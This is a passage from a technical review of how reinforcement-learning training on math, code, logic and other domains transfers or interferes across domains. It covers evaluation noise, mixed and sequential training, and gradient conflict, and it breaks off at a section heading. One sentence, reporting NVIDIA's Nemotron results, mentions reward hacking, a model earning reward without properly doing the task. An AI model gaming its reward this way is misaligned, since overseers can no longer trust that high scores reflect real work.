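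The experiment compares two trained models with each other, not with the starting model. It shows that training on harder math led to a lower HumanEval score than training on mixed math, but that lower score, 73.1%, may still be higher than the starting model's. The changes on the two table tests are too small to interpret. For evaluations during training, Cheng and colleagues used at most 200 problems per test and one attempt at each, so 3 points is no more than six problems. The HumanEval difference is larger, at about 15 problems out of 164.

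Cheng and colleagues conclude that a more balanced range of difficulty, or some data from the other domains, may protect transfer better than increasingly difficult math problems. Their result also makes it risky to compare studies by domain name alone. If one study finds that training on math harms coding performance and another finds that it helps, they may have used math problems of different difficulty.

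### Few problems and few runs

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and testing the same model again will often give a different score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B ten times and found an average score of 12.3% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If two models both vary this much and each takes the test once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points. The gap would then have to be at least around 9 points, or nearly three problems, to stand out clearly from chance.

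All of Li and colleagues' AIME scores are whole numbers of problems out of 30, which is what a single attempt at each problem produces. The one-problem changes they report after code training are therefore uninformative. Hardware can matter this much too, since Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's AIME score vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

More attempts per problem make scores less noisy. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME 2024 with eight attempts at each problem. With 32 attempts, it was between 0.7 and 1.2 points for the three models tested in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026). The models differ, but the drop is about what we would expect, since four times as many independent attempts should halve this kind of noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repetitions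 on small tests.

Extra attempts measure one trained model more precisely, but they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. A training run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can produce models with different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

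The amount of noise depends on the setup. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a study of AI agents that devise training recipes for other models, gives results for three seeds on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model Yang and colleagues used. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 5.6 on math and another 6.9 on code. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports much steadier reinforcement learning on code, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models and at most about 0.5 for 32B models.

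A researcher therefore can't use an error bar from a different experiment. Yang and colleagues' 77-point gain on logic puzzles after logic training is far larger than any of these figures, but their gains of 2 to 4 points on the 36 puzzle types after training on other domains are not.

Some gains from reinforcement learning are too large to be noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a publicly available model that another group had trained from Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 77.9% on MATH500, compared with 64.6% for the base model, and both scores varied by about a point. They also tested models trained further from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and most of these showed no significant gain. The distilled model had already learned to write long solutions by imitation, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to bring out.

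### Scores that disagree within a paper

Li and colleagues report two different AIME 2024 scores for the base model after Knights-and-Knaves training, 20.00% in the main puzzle results and 10.00% in the template comparison. The model's other six scores are the same in both, to two decimal places. Each AIME score is also consistent with the average calculated from it, so neither is just a misprint in one cell. The untrained model scored 10.00%, so puzzle training either doubled the AIME score or left it unchanged, depending on which figure is right.

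The second conflict is in the coding results. Li and colleagues report that the instruct model averaged 62.60% on coding after the same training, but its scores of 74.39% on HumanEval and 62.80% on MBPP average 68.60%. The average before training was 72.87%, so the loss is 10.3 points based on the reported average, or 4.3 points based on the two scores, all of it from HumanEval.

Yang and colleagues also report two accuracies for training on a single domain, one from the training logs and one from a final evaluation. For math training, MATH500 accuracy is 66.3% in the logs and 82.8% in the final evaluation. For logic training, accuracy is higher in the logs, at 97.7% compared with 88.1%. These gaps of 16.5 and 9.6 points are larger than many of the transfer effects in the same study, so a comparison is reliable only if both scores come from the same kind of evaluation.

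### What a convincing test of interference needs

Four controls would address most of these problems: using the same template for training and testing, repeating each training run with several seeds, sampling many answers per problem on small tests, and including an instruct model as a starting point. An instruct model can already follow answer formats, so it has less to gain or lose from learning one. None of the three main single-domain studies uses all four controls.

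| Control | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched templates | Yes | Not stated | Same system prompt in every run |
| Repeated training seeds | None reported | One seed listed | None reported |
| Many samples per problem | No, on AIME | Not stated for the transfer results | 8 on AIME, 1 on other tests |
| Instruct starting point | Yes, as well as base | No | No |

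Cheng and colleagues took other precautions against format effects. They trained until accuracy stopped rising, which gave the model time to learn the form of the answers, and they used a 32B base model that follows instructions better than their 7B one. The pattern of transfer was very similar at both sizes, which makes format a less likely explanation for their main result, that logic puzzles need their own training data. Repeated runs with different seeds would still be needed to show how much any single result might vary.

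Rereading the outputs is an easier check. Lyu's method needs only the stored answers and a second extractor, with no new training. Yin and colleagues similarly sorted the base model's MATH500 errors and found that few were about formatting. Applying the same process to Li and colleagues' coding outputs would show how many of the failed programs were actually wrong.

### Losses in models that already follow formats

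Some losses remain even when the template matches and the starting model has been instruction-tuned. In Li and colleagues' study, training the instruct model on Logic Puzzle Baron's grid puzzles lowered its CountDown score from 24.35% to 2.47%. The CountDown test has more than 1,300 problems, so a 22-point drop is too large to be sampling noise. Training on Knights-and-Knaves lowered the same model's Zebra score from 31.50% to 17.91%.

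Li and colleagues suspect that the grid puzzles' fixed format led the model to overfit. Its CountDown score rose early in training and fell later, which is consistent with overfitting. When they trained the instruct model on both puzzle sets together, it scored 30.30% on CountDown and 36.62% on Zebra, both higher than before training. More varied data prevented both losses, at least in this one run.

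Format may still be involved. The Zebra test requires JSON, and a model trained for 25 passes through the data to list who is a knight and who is a knave may stop producing it. The instruct model could follow that format before training, so if it no longer can, it has lost an ability that users need. That loss is real interference even if the model's logical reasoning is intact.

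## Training on all domains in one run

In the puzzle experiments, training on one set of puzzles worsened the instruct model's performance on other tasks, while training on two sets together did not. Mixed training combines whole domains in the same way. In the simplest version, the developer pools and shuffles all the datasets without adjusting their proportions.

A router sends each answer to the verifier for its domain. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter much if one domain's verifier gives higher scores than another's. *CogEvol* (2026) makes this point about a model that generates teaching slides and web pages. The domains still affect one another, because each update combines gradients from all the prompts in the batch.

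### Three domains, in pairs and together

Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of math, code and puzzles. The math data combines DeepScaleR and CountDown, and the puzzle data combines both puzzle sets. The table gives the average score for each domain (three math tests, two coding tests and two puzzle tests) and the average over all seven tests.

| Training data | Math | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
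|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 | 31.50 |
| Math | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 | 45.11 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 | 35.78 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 | 50.72 |
| Math + puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 | 48.36 |
| Puzzles + code | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 | 50.89 |
| Math + code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 | 48.92 |
| All three | 49.75 | 73.63 | 49.73 | 56.57 |

Training on all three domains gave the highest overall average, 56.57, compared with 50.89 for the best pair, puzzles and code.

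Training on math and puzzles together lowered the coding average by 22.56 points from the base model. Math alone lowered it by 3.23 points and puzzles alone raised it by 3.89, so if the effects simply added up, the average would have stayed about the same. The whole loss was on HumanEval, where the score rose slightly early in training and then fell sharply. A change in answer format may explain much of the drop.

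Adding code to the mixture prevented the loss. The model trained on all three domains scored 78.66% on HumanEval, compared with 25.00% without the code data, and its coding average was almost the same as after training on code alone. When the batches include code, a change that makes the model's programs fail, whether through format or reasoning, lowers its reward, so training can correct it. Domains left out of the mixture don't get this correction.

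When Li and colleagues trained on all three domains instead of puzzles alone, the puzzle score fell from 61.98 to 49.73. Most of the drop was on Knights-and-Knaves, which fell from 89.29% to 68.14%. Li and colleagues conclude that puzzles require a high degree of specialization, but the training settings also changed. Every run that included math used larger batches, eight answers per prompt instead of five, and 12 planned passes through the data instead of the 25 for puzzles alone. Some of the loss may therefore come from less practice on each puzzle.

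The run on puzzles and code is a better comparison, because the settings for those two domains differ mainly in the number of passes (15 for code, 25 for puzzles). Adding code still lowered the score on Knights-and-Knaves, the narrower test, to 75.00%, while the Zebra score rose slightly, from 34.66% to 35.30%.

### How an average can hide a loss

Training on math and puzzles raised the overall average by 16.86 points, even though the HumanEval score fell by 45. The increase came mainly from CountDown (up 65 points) and Knights-and-Knaves (up 51 points), which use the same kinds of problems as the training data. Across the other five tests, including HumanEval, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

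Knights-and-Knaves also explains why training on puzzles alone looks so good overall. The model's score on that one test rose from 17.86% to 89.29%, which accounts for more than half of the increase in its seven-test average. Li and colleagues themselves treat the puzzle-only average as an outlier for this reason. Leaving the test out changes the ranking:

| Training data | All seven tests | Without Knights-and-Knaves |
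|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 50.72 | 44.30 |
| Puzzles + code | 50.89 | 46.87 |
| Math | 45.11 | 48.22 |
| Math + code | 48.92 | 53.08 |
| All three | 56.57 | 54.64 |

Puzzle training drops from well above math training to below it. The three-domain mixture still ranks first, but its lead over the best two-domain mixture shrinks from 5.7 points to 1.6. That lead depends on AIME, where the three-domain model solved seven problems and the math-and-code model solved three. Each model attempted the 30 problems only once, so this is weak evidence that adding puzzles to math and code improves general ability.

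The individual test scores are the only reliable way to see whether a mixture has hurt performance on any of the tests. Averaging the three domain scores instead of the seven test scores would not be reliable either, because Knights-and-Knaves is half of the puzzle score and would count for a sixth of the total instead of a seventh.

### Six domains in equal amounts

Cheng and colleagues combined their six samples of 3,000 problems into one training set of 18,000. On most tests, the resulting model matched or outperformed the model trained only on the domain being tested. Results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues saw little sign of interference but caution that a larger and more varied set of domains might need more careful balancing.

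Choosing each model's checkpoint by its best overall average may have favored the mixed model. The checkpoint chosen for the logic-only model, for example, was not necessarily its best on logic.

During mixed training, rewards rose steeply in all six domains within the first few hundred gradient updates. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as positive transfer, but the batches included problems from every domain, so rewards could have risen without any transfer.

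Training rewards can also misrepresent how well a model will do on new problems. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of open models, mixed runs earned lower training rewards in each domain than single-domain runs did, but the mixed models scored about as well or better on separate tests. A model trained on one domain can get very good at earning that domain's reward without improving as much on the tests.

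### Changes in response length

Mixed training can also change the length of a model's answers. In Cheng and colleagues' single-domain runs, answers lengthened in math and science, shortened in code, logic and table tasks, and stayed about the same length in simulation. In the mixed run, logic answers first lengthened and then shortened, whereas they had shortened steadily in the logic-only run. Table answers stayed short in both runs.

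Cheng and colleagues suggest that representations shared with other domains influenced the length of the logic answers. Updates from math and science may have made the model write longer answers in every domain, until the logic rewards favored shorter ones again. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, but the logic curves show that domains can affect one another's answers in ways that a final accuracy score doesn't measure.

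### Equal data per domain is not an equal budget

The mixed run in Cheng and colleagues' study used the same 3,000 logic problems as the logic-only run, plus 15,000 problems from five other domains, so it had six times as much data in total. The result shows that adding the other domains does little harm to logic performance, but not that a developer with a fixed amount of computing time could split it across six domains and get the same logic score.

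In a mixed run, the model sees each problem less often over the same number of training steps. Cheng and colleagues used batches of 512 prompts, so one pass takes about six steps for the 3,000 logic problems and 35 for the 18,000 mixed problems. If both runs stopped after 60 steps, the logic-only model would have seen each logic problem about ten times, and the mixed model fewer than two. They instead trained until accuracy stopped improving, which gave the mixed model time to catch up.

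*CogEvol* reports lower scores from training on two tasks together than from training on them in sequence. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for one pass on equal numbers of slide and web-page prompts scored 74.1 on slides and 59.0 on pages. With sequential training, the slide score peaked at 76.8 and the page score reached 61.7. The paper attributes the lower page score in the mixed run to each task supplying only half of the gradient. However, the sequential model had already learned to make slides when its page training began, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a training budget.

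*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a domain can manage with less of its own data. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, so it could already follow answer formats before reinforcement learning. They then trained five domain experts for 400 steps each and one mixed model for 1,000 steps, always with 128 prompts per step. The mixed run simply pooled the five datasets. If it drew prompts in proportion to their sizes, it saw fewer from each domain than that domain's expert did:

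| Domain | Domain prompts, expert | Domain prompts, mixed (approx.) | Test | Before RL | Expert | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 51,200 | 32,000 | AIME 2025 | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 |
| Code | 51,200 | 28,000 | LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.00 | 58.86 | 56.57 |
| Science | 51,200 | 29,000 | GPQA-Diamond | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 |
| Instruction following | 51,200 | 24,000 | IFBench | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 |
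| Tool use | 51,200 | 15,000 | BFCL v3 | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 |

The mixed model did about as well as the experts after training on 30% to 60% as many prompts from each domain. Tool use did not improve when the model trained on any other single domain, but the mixed model slightly outperformed the tool-use expert with less than a third of its tool-use prompts. The researchers suggest that the other domains help with tool use once the model is also practicing tool calls.

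Most of these differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them, so the absence of a large loss is more convincing than any single gain. The mixed model also trained for two and a half times as many steps as each expert, though it used less data per domain.

### The choice of baseline

Li and colleagues' results suggest more interference than those of Cheng and colleagues, partly because of the baselines. Li and colleagues' three-domain model scored 2 points higher on math than a model trained on math alone, but it only matched the single-domain model on code and scored 12 points lower on puzzles. The loss on puzzles is not visible in the comparison with the base model, which shows gains of 27 points on math, 6 on code and 41 on puzzles. Cheng and colleagues judged their mixture only against single-domain models, but their results show no comparable loss.

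The mixtures also differed. Cheng and colleagues included all six of the domains they tested, with equal amounts of data from each. Li and colleagues' largest coding loss came from a mixture without code. Their datasets contain 20,000 math problems, 12,000 coding problems and 7,800 puzzles, so puzzles, the domain that lost the most, would make up only about a fifth of the training data if all of it were pooled. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

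A third baseline is the best model trained on any single domain. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the mixed model scored almost as high as the science expert on GPQA, but the math expert scored 58.46%, nearly five points higher than either. A developer who wants only the highest GPQA score would do better to train on math alone than on the mixture.

### Where mixed training still falls short

NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models on many domains at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that this was more stable than the company's earlier practice of training in stages, and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds that training on 21 environments together produced steady gains, while training on just one caused severe losses on other benchmarks. NVIDIA filtered its prompts and planned their order, so these results don't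 show that mixing domains without those steps would work as well. They also don't show that a model trained on many domains matches a specialist in the specialist's own domain.

Several studies find that training on all domains in one run produces a model that does worse than models trained on a single domain. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained Qwen3-4B on math, code, chat and instruction following, both separately and together. The mixed model did clearly worse than the single-domain models in every domain except code, where the gap was smaller. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that models trained on mixtures of math and chat consistently did worse than the best specialists, and that changing the proportions did not close the gap.

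Both of these mixtures include chat, whereas the five-domain mixture in *To Mix or To Merge* had no separate chat domain. Chat could be harder to combine with problems that have a single correct result, because it may call for a different style of answer. But gaps also appear without chat. *RM-OPD* (2026) studies models trained to judge other models' answers, with a reward for correct verdicts. Adding code to a mixture of safety and math raised accuracy on code judgments from 91.57% to 93.39%, but lowered it on math from 96.42% to 93.96% and on safety from 68.92% to 67.97%.

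Whether to mix domains or train on one first may also depend on the pair. Yang and colleagues found that mixed training worked best for logic and science, while training on math first worked better for math and science.

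## Training on one domain after another

Sequential training takes the domains one at a time, so each stage can have its own learning rate, answer length and number of answers per prompt. A developer can also add a new domain to a finished model without starting again. But the same data can produce quite different models depending on which domain comes first.

### Why the order can matter

Each stage trains on only one domain, so nothing in that stage corrects changes that make the model worse at the others. This tends to favor the last domain. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and then on chat and math in either order. The model averaged 62.3 on math tests and 42.1 on chat tests when math came last, and 60.3 and 44.9 when chat came last. The overall average was 48.3 in both cases.

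Earlier stages also affect how much the model can learn later, because it learns from its own answers. If a stage makes those answers more alike, more groups of answers in the next stage will be entirely right or entirely wrong and produce no update. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy, the randomness of the model's choice of each token, after training on single domains. Training on math or code lowered entropy on all four kinds of task tested, and training on creative writing raised it. A math stage can therefore change how widely the model explores in a later stage that has little to do with math.

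### Math and science in both orders

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on pairs of domains in both orders and compared the results with their single-domain models.

| Training | MATH500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| That domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Math, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then math | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on science before math led to lower scores in both subjects. Science accuracy fell gradually during the math stage, so the model was forgetting science. Forgetting can't explain the lower math score, because math came last. If that loss is real, the science stage made the model worse at learning math.

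The 25.4% on GPQA is about the score expected from guessing, but the model would also score about that if it were still 38% accurate and the grader could no longer read a third of its answers.

Training on science lowered logic accuracy whether it came before or after the logic training. A model trained only on Knights-and-Knaves, the logic task, scored 88.1%. Science training afterwards lowered this to 83.0%, and a model trained on science first reached only 80.5%. Training on math or the mix of 36 puzzle types changed logic accuracy by at most 2.1 points in either order.

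Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and scores on this base model can vary enough between seeds that a five-point loss could be due to chance. The 13-point fall in science is less likely to be due to chance.

### Three domains in sequence

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on math, science and logic one after another, in all six possible orders, and once on a mixture of the three. The averages below are calculated from the three scores.

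| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three single-domain models | 82.76 | 38.28 | 88.14 | 69.73 |
| Logic → math → science | 84.00 | 36.67 | 87.31 | 69.33 |
| Math → logic → science | 82.56 | 35.86 | 83.00 | 67.14 |
| Math → science → logic | 82.80 | 37.98 | 75.91 | 65.56 |
| Logic → science → math | 76.96 | 29.29 | 81.71 | 62.65 |
| Science → logic → math | 77.96 | 30.40 | 76.20 | 61.52 |
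| Science → math → logic | 78.24 | 26.97 | 63.80 | 56.34 |
| Mixed | 80.44 | 40.00 | 95.37 | 71.94 |

The mixed run had the highest average, 2.6 points above the best sequence and 15.6 above the worst. The paper prints the best sequence's average as 69.99, which would put it just above the three single-domain models instead of just below them. Mixing did best on science and logic, but three sequences beat it on math. In a second set of runs, with the 36 puzzle types in place of logic, mixing again came first, but by only 0.6 points.

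The two lowest logic scores came from the sequences that trained on logic last, so forgetting can't be the only problem. Training on math and science first seems to have made the model less able to learn the logic puzzles. Lower entropy is one possible reason, but Yang and colleagues did not test any explanation.

The two sets of runs contain twelve sequences in total, which partly compensates for the lack of repeated runs. In the six with math before science, math scores ranged from 80.5% to 84.0% and science scores from 35.9% to 39.4%. In the six with science first, math scores ranged from 77.0% to 79.7% and science scores from 26.3% to 32.4%. The ranges don't overlap for either subject. Sequences that begin the same way could share a checkpoint, so they may not be fully independent, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

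The experiment therefore shows that changing only the order of the domains can lower a model's score by many points. But it covers only one small base model and one training set per domain, so it doesn't establish that math should generally come before science. Part of the effect may also come from answer formats, which differ between the math and science questions.

### How developers choose an order

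In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained on math before code because code takes longer to verify. Checking 1,024 answers took 3.9 seconds for math and 552.4 seconds for code, about 140 times as long. They started from models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They averaged scores over 64 attempts per problem on AIME and eight on LiveCodeBench.

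| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after math | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 |
| 7B, after code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 14B, start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 14B, after math | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| 14B, after code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 |

The math stage improved coding too, and the code stage changed the AIME scores by no more than a point in either direction. Code training reached a higher score starting from the math checkpoint than from the original model, although the model that started from the math checkpoint had more training overall. The results show that math before code works well, but they don't show that the reverse order would do worse. Chen and colleagues finished with a second math stage that allowed longer answers, and they found this order slightly better than completing all the math training first.

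NVIDIA also trained its later Nemotron-Cascade models in stages. Zhang and colleagues took their training order (instruction following, then chat, then math) from Nemotron-Cascade 2, and they say it did best in that project's validation tests. After each stage, Nemotron-Cascade 2 also uses the best checkpoint so far in each domain as a teacher to recover lost performance before the next stage.

Omni-Thinker instead derives the order from measurements of forgetting. Four domains can come in 24 orders, which is too many to try. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each domain separately and measured the effect on the others. They then made two simplifying assumptions: training on a domain changes another domain's accuracy by the same proportion whenever it happens, and a full stage on a domain always brings it to the same accuracy. Under these assumptions, only the stages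 after a domain's own stage affect its final score:

```
log(final accuracy on k) = log(accuracy right after training on k)
                         + sum, over each later domain j, of the effect of j on k
```

The effect of domain j on domain k is the log of the accuracy on k after training only on j, minus the log of the accuracy on k before training. If training on other domains lowers accuracy on a domain, that domain should come late in the sequence, when few stages remain that could harm it.

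The single-domain scores illustrate this. The question-answering (QA) data cover graduate-level subjects, and the writing score is a win rate against GPT-4. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Trained on | Code | Math | QA | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 55.5 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| Code | 36.1 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 71.6 |
| Math | 29.9 | 56.9 | 37.9 | 74.2 |
| QA | 30.5 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 63.0 |
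| Writing | 30.1 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 78.3 |
| Average change from training on the other three | +1.9% | −0.2% | −3.6% | −6.2% |

Writing performance drops the most from training on other domains, mainly QA, so writing comes last in the training order. Ordering the domains from least to most easily forgotten gives code, math, QA, writing.

Training in this order beat mixed training in all four domains, averaging 58.1 against 54.7. Both runs used every prompt once, so neither had more training data. The largest gain was in math, from 54.8 to 60.4, but over half of that came from a single test, AMC23, where the score rose from 51 to 70.

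### The same order on a newer model

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which could already reason at length, on the domains in Omni-Thinker's order. They used 5,120 training examples per domain and kept, from each stage, the checkpoint that did best on that stage's domain.

| After | Code | Math | QA | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
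| No training | 29.57 | 43.19 | 60.64 | 82.44 | 53.96 |
| Code | 52.67 | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 | 63.90 |
| Math | 50.69 | 66.49 | 60.52 | 81.44 | 64.79 |
| QA | 50.99 | 59.90 | 62.34 | 81.79 | 63.76 |
| Writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| Return to math | 51.05 | 66.04 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |
| Mixed training instead | 48.61 | 64.80 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |

The QA stage raised the QA score by 1.8 points but lowered the math score by 6.6, nearly all of the math stage's gain. After all four stages, the model had a lower average score than the model trained on mixed data. Li, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with the same order.

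These scores also show that one domain's effect on another can reverse during training, so an effect measured on the original model may not predict what a later stage will do. When Ding and colleagues trained the original model on QA alone, its math score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. When they trained the model on QA after math, its math score fell.

Reversing the order of the two domains caused little damage. Training on QA and then math gave 63.00 on QA and 65.33 on math, close to the 63.31 and 66.84 of models trained on one domain alone. In Yang and colleagues' study, however, training on science and then math was the harmful order. The models and data differ, so the best order for one model may be bad for another.

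Ding and colleagues then trained the final checkpoint on math again, using only math problems, a step they call a refresh. This raised the math score from 57.66 to 66.04 and changed the other three scores by less than 0.6 points. Retraining on all four domains at once raised math only to 63.54 and gave a lower average than the refresh, 65.82.

The refresh took 135 steps, which is short compared with the whole sequence but not with the original math stage, which took 180. The sequence took 1,350 steps including the refresh, and mixed training took 1,035, counting only the steps up to each selected checkpoint. These are all single runs, so the refreshed model's 0.8-point lead over mixed training is weak evidence that it is better. The recovery in math is much larger, and it remains without AIME 2025, which Ding and colleagues used both to choose math checkpoints and to test them.

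When the test was repeated on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family, QA training lowered the math score from 48.14 to 47.56, and a 45-step refresh raised it to 48.76. These changes are in the same direction as in the earlier test, but a loss of 0.6 points in one run is too small to confirm the effect.

### Where the damage lies

During mixed training, the math and QA gradients over the whole network were nearly orthogonal, so they showed no general conflict. Ding and colleagues therefore looked at smaller parts of the network. In each single-domain model, 77% to 89% of the parameters had barely changed from their starting values.

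They next compared neurons in the network's feed-forward layers. For each domain, they took the 10% of neurons in each layer that training had changed most. Any two domains shared fewer than a third of these. They also took the 10% that were most active while the model worked on each domain's problems. Math and QA shared about two thirds of these, more than any other pair, while writing shared fewer than half with any other domain. QA training can therefore harm math by changing neurons that the model also uses for math, even if math training barely changed them.

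The direction in which training changes neurons also matters. Among neurons that math and code training both changed a lot, the changes were mostly in the same direction. For math and QA, the changes were in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

To test whether changes to these neurons caused the loss in math accuracy, Ding and colleagues reversed some of the changes from QA training, without training the model further. They ranked neurons by how active they were in both domains, how much QA training had changed them, and how far that change opposed the change from math training. Restoring the top 1.3% to their values before the QA stage recovered 20% of the lost math accuracy, while restoring a random 1.3% recovered none. When they included units in the attention layers and restored 9.8% in total, they recovered 57% of the loss and lost only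 0.13 points on QA.

This experiment is better evidence than the overlap figures because it changes the parameters and measures the result. But it only weakly supports the role of shared activity. Leaving activity out of the ranking still recovered 18%, whereas leaving out either of the other two factors cut the recovery to about 10%. The larger restoration also left more than 40% of the loss.

### A local theory of damage and repair

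Ding and colleagues explain how a small change to the parameters could do so much harm. Let δ be the change that the QA stage makes to the parameters. The resulting change in the math loss, a smooth measure of how badly the model does at math, is

```
change in math loss = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ
```

Here g is the gradient of the math loss at the end of the math stage, and H describes the curvature of the loss, averaged along the straight line from that checkpoint to the checkpoint after the QA stage.

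The first term is the slope. If math training has nearly converged, g is close to zero and this term is small, so little of the damage can be predicted from the gradients.

The second term depends on direction as well as distance. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of 0.1 in the first direction adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss, while a move of 1 in the second adds only 0.05. A small QA update can therefore do a lot of harm to math if it moves the model in a direction where the math loss has high curvature.

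We can also split δ into v, the part that a partial restoration removes, and r, the part that it leaves. The curvature term becomes

```
½ vᵀHv + vᵀHr + ½ rᵀHr
```

The middle term is the interaction between the two parts. The harm done by the restored neurons can be worked out separately from the rest only if this term is small.

The same steep directions help explain the quick recovery. Gradient descent moves fastest where the loss is steep, so it corrects the most harmful displacements first. For the part of the displacement that lies in the shared neurons' parameters, Ding and colleagues derive the bound

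```
distance after t steps ≤ (1 − αμ)^t × starting distance + allowance
```

where α is the step size and μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in question. If αμ were 0.02, for example, the first term would shrink to about 7% of its initial size in 135 steps. The allowance covers influence from the rest of the network and any slope that remained at the end of the math stage.

A separate bound on the harm the refresh can do to other domains grows with the number of steps, which is an argument for stopping early. When Ding and colleagues returned to code after a math stage, the first steps improved code with little loss in math, but longer training lowered the math score more visibly.

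Ding and colleagues' measurements support only part of this account. At the math checkpoint, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the direction they had chosen to restore as in comparable random directions. But the recovery bound requires positive curvature, and by the end of the QA stage the measured curvature in that direction was negative. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, whereas the runs used an adaptive optimizer and generated new answers at every step. The researchers therefore present the theory as a conditional explanation and chose the length of the refresh by experiment.

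### Correcting updates during later stages

CARE-RL tries to limit damage during training rather than repair it afterward, as the refresh does. After each stage, Zhang and colleagues extract the main directions of the change in each layer's weights, keeping enough to account for 95% of the change's squared size. They treat these as the directions in which the model gained the earlier skill.

In later stages, they split every proposed update into three parts and rescale two of them:

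```
new update = 1.2 × (part along earlier directions)
           + 0.2 × (part against them)
           + the rest, unchanged
```

When an update would partly undo an earlier stage, the correction therefore removes four fifths of the part that opposes that stage and doesn't affect changes in unrelated directions. On Qwen3-4B, this correction alone raised the overall average from 48.3 to 49.5, with gains in math, chat and instruction following. Adding a new reward model for chat raised the average further, to 50.7.

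If Ding and colleagues are right, the correction could still miss some damage. It doesn't weaken an update at right angles to the earlier changes, even if that update moves the model in a direction the earlier skill is sensitive to. Zhang and colleagues also tested the full correction with only one order of domains, so we don't know how much it would help if the domains were badly ordered.

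## How the gradients of different domains combine

In a mixed run, there is no earlier stage to protect. The domains' gradients meet in every step, and the optimizer applies one combined update to the shared parameters. Let g_d be the gradient of the expected reward on domain d, which is the direction that raises that reward fastest. The combined gradient is

```
g = Σ_d p_d · g_d
```

where the p_d are the mixture weights. A small step of size η along g changes the expected reward on domain A by approximately

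```
η · (g_A · g) = η · ( p_A·|g_A|² + Σ over other domains d of p_d·(g_A · g_d) )
```

Domain A's own gradient contributes p_A·|g_A|² to A's gain, and this term is never negative. Another domain reduces A's gain if its gradient has a negative inner product with g_A, which is called gradient conflict. Gradient imbalance, which can occur without conflict, means that the other domain's gradient is so large that it makes up nearly all of the combined update.

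### When a conflict becomes a loss

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and two equally weighted domains have the gradients g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.5, 1). The gradients conflict, since their inner product is −0.5 and their cosine is −0.45. Ignoring the common factor of one half, the combined gradient is (0.5, 1). A step along it raises the reward on both domains, but more slowly than each domain's own gradient would. The rate is 0.5 instead of 1 on A, and 0.75 instead of 1.25 on B.

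If B's gradient were three times as long, (−1.5, 3), the sum would be (−0.5, 3) and the reward on A would fall. For two equally weighted domains with conflicting gradients, a small step harms A only if

```
|g_B| / |g_A| > 1 / |cosine|
```

At a cosine of −0.45, B's gradient has to be more than 2.2 times as long as A's.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that conflict alone isn't harmful, since averaging the gradients is the right way to improve the average objective. It expects harm when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and curvature is high. High curvature makes the gradients change quickly over the length of a step, so the step improves the dominant task less, and damages the other task more, than their gradients predict.

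### Removing the opposing part

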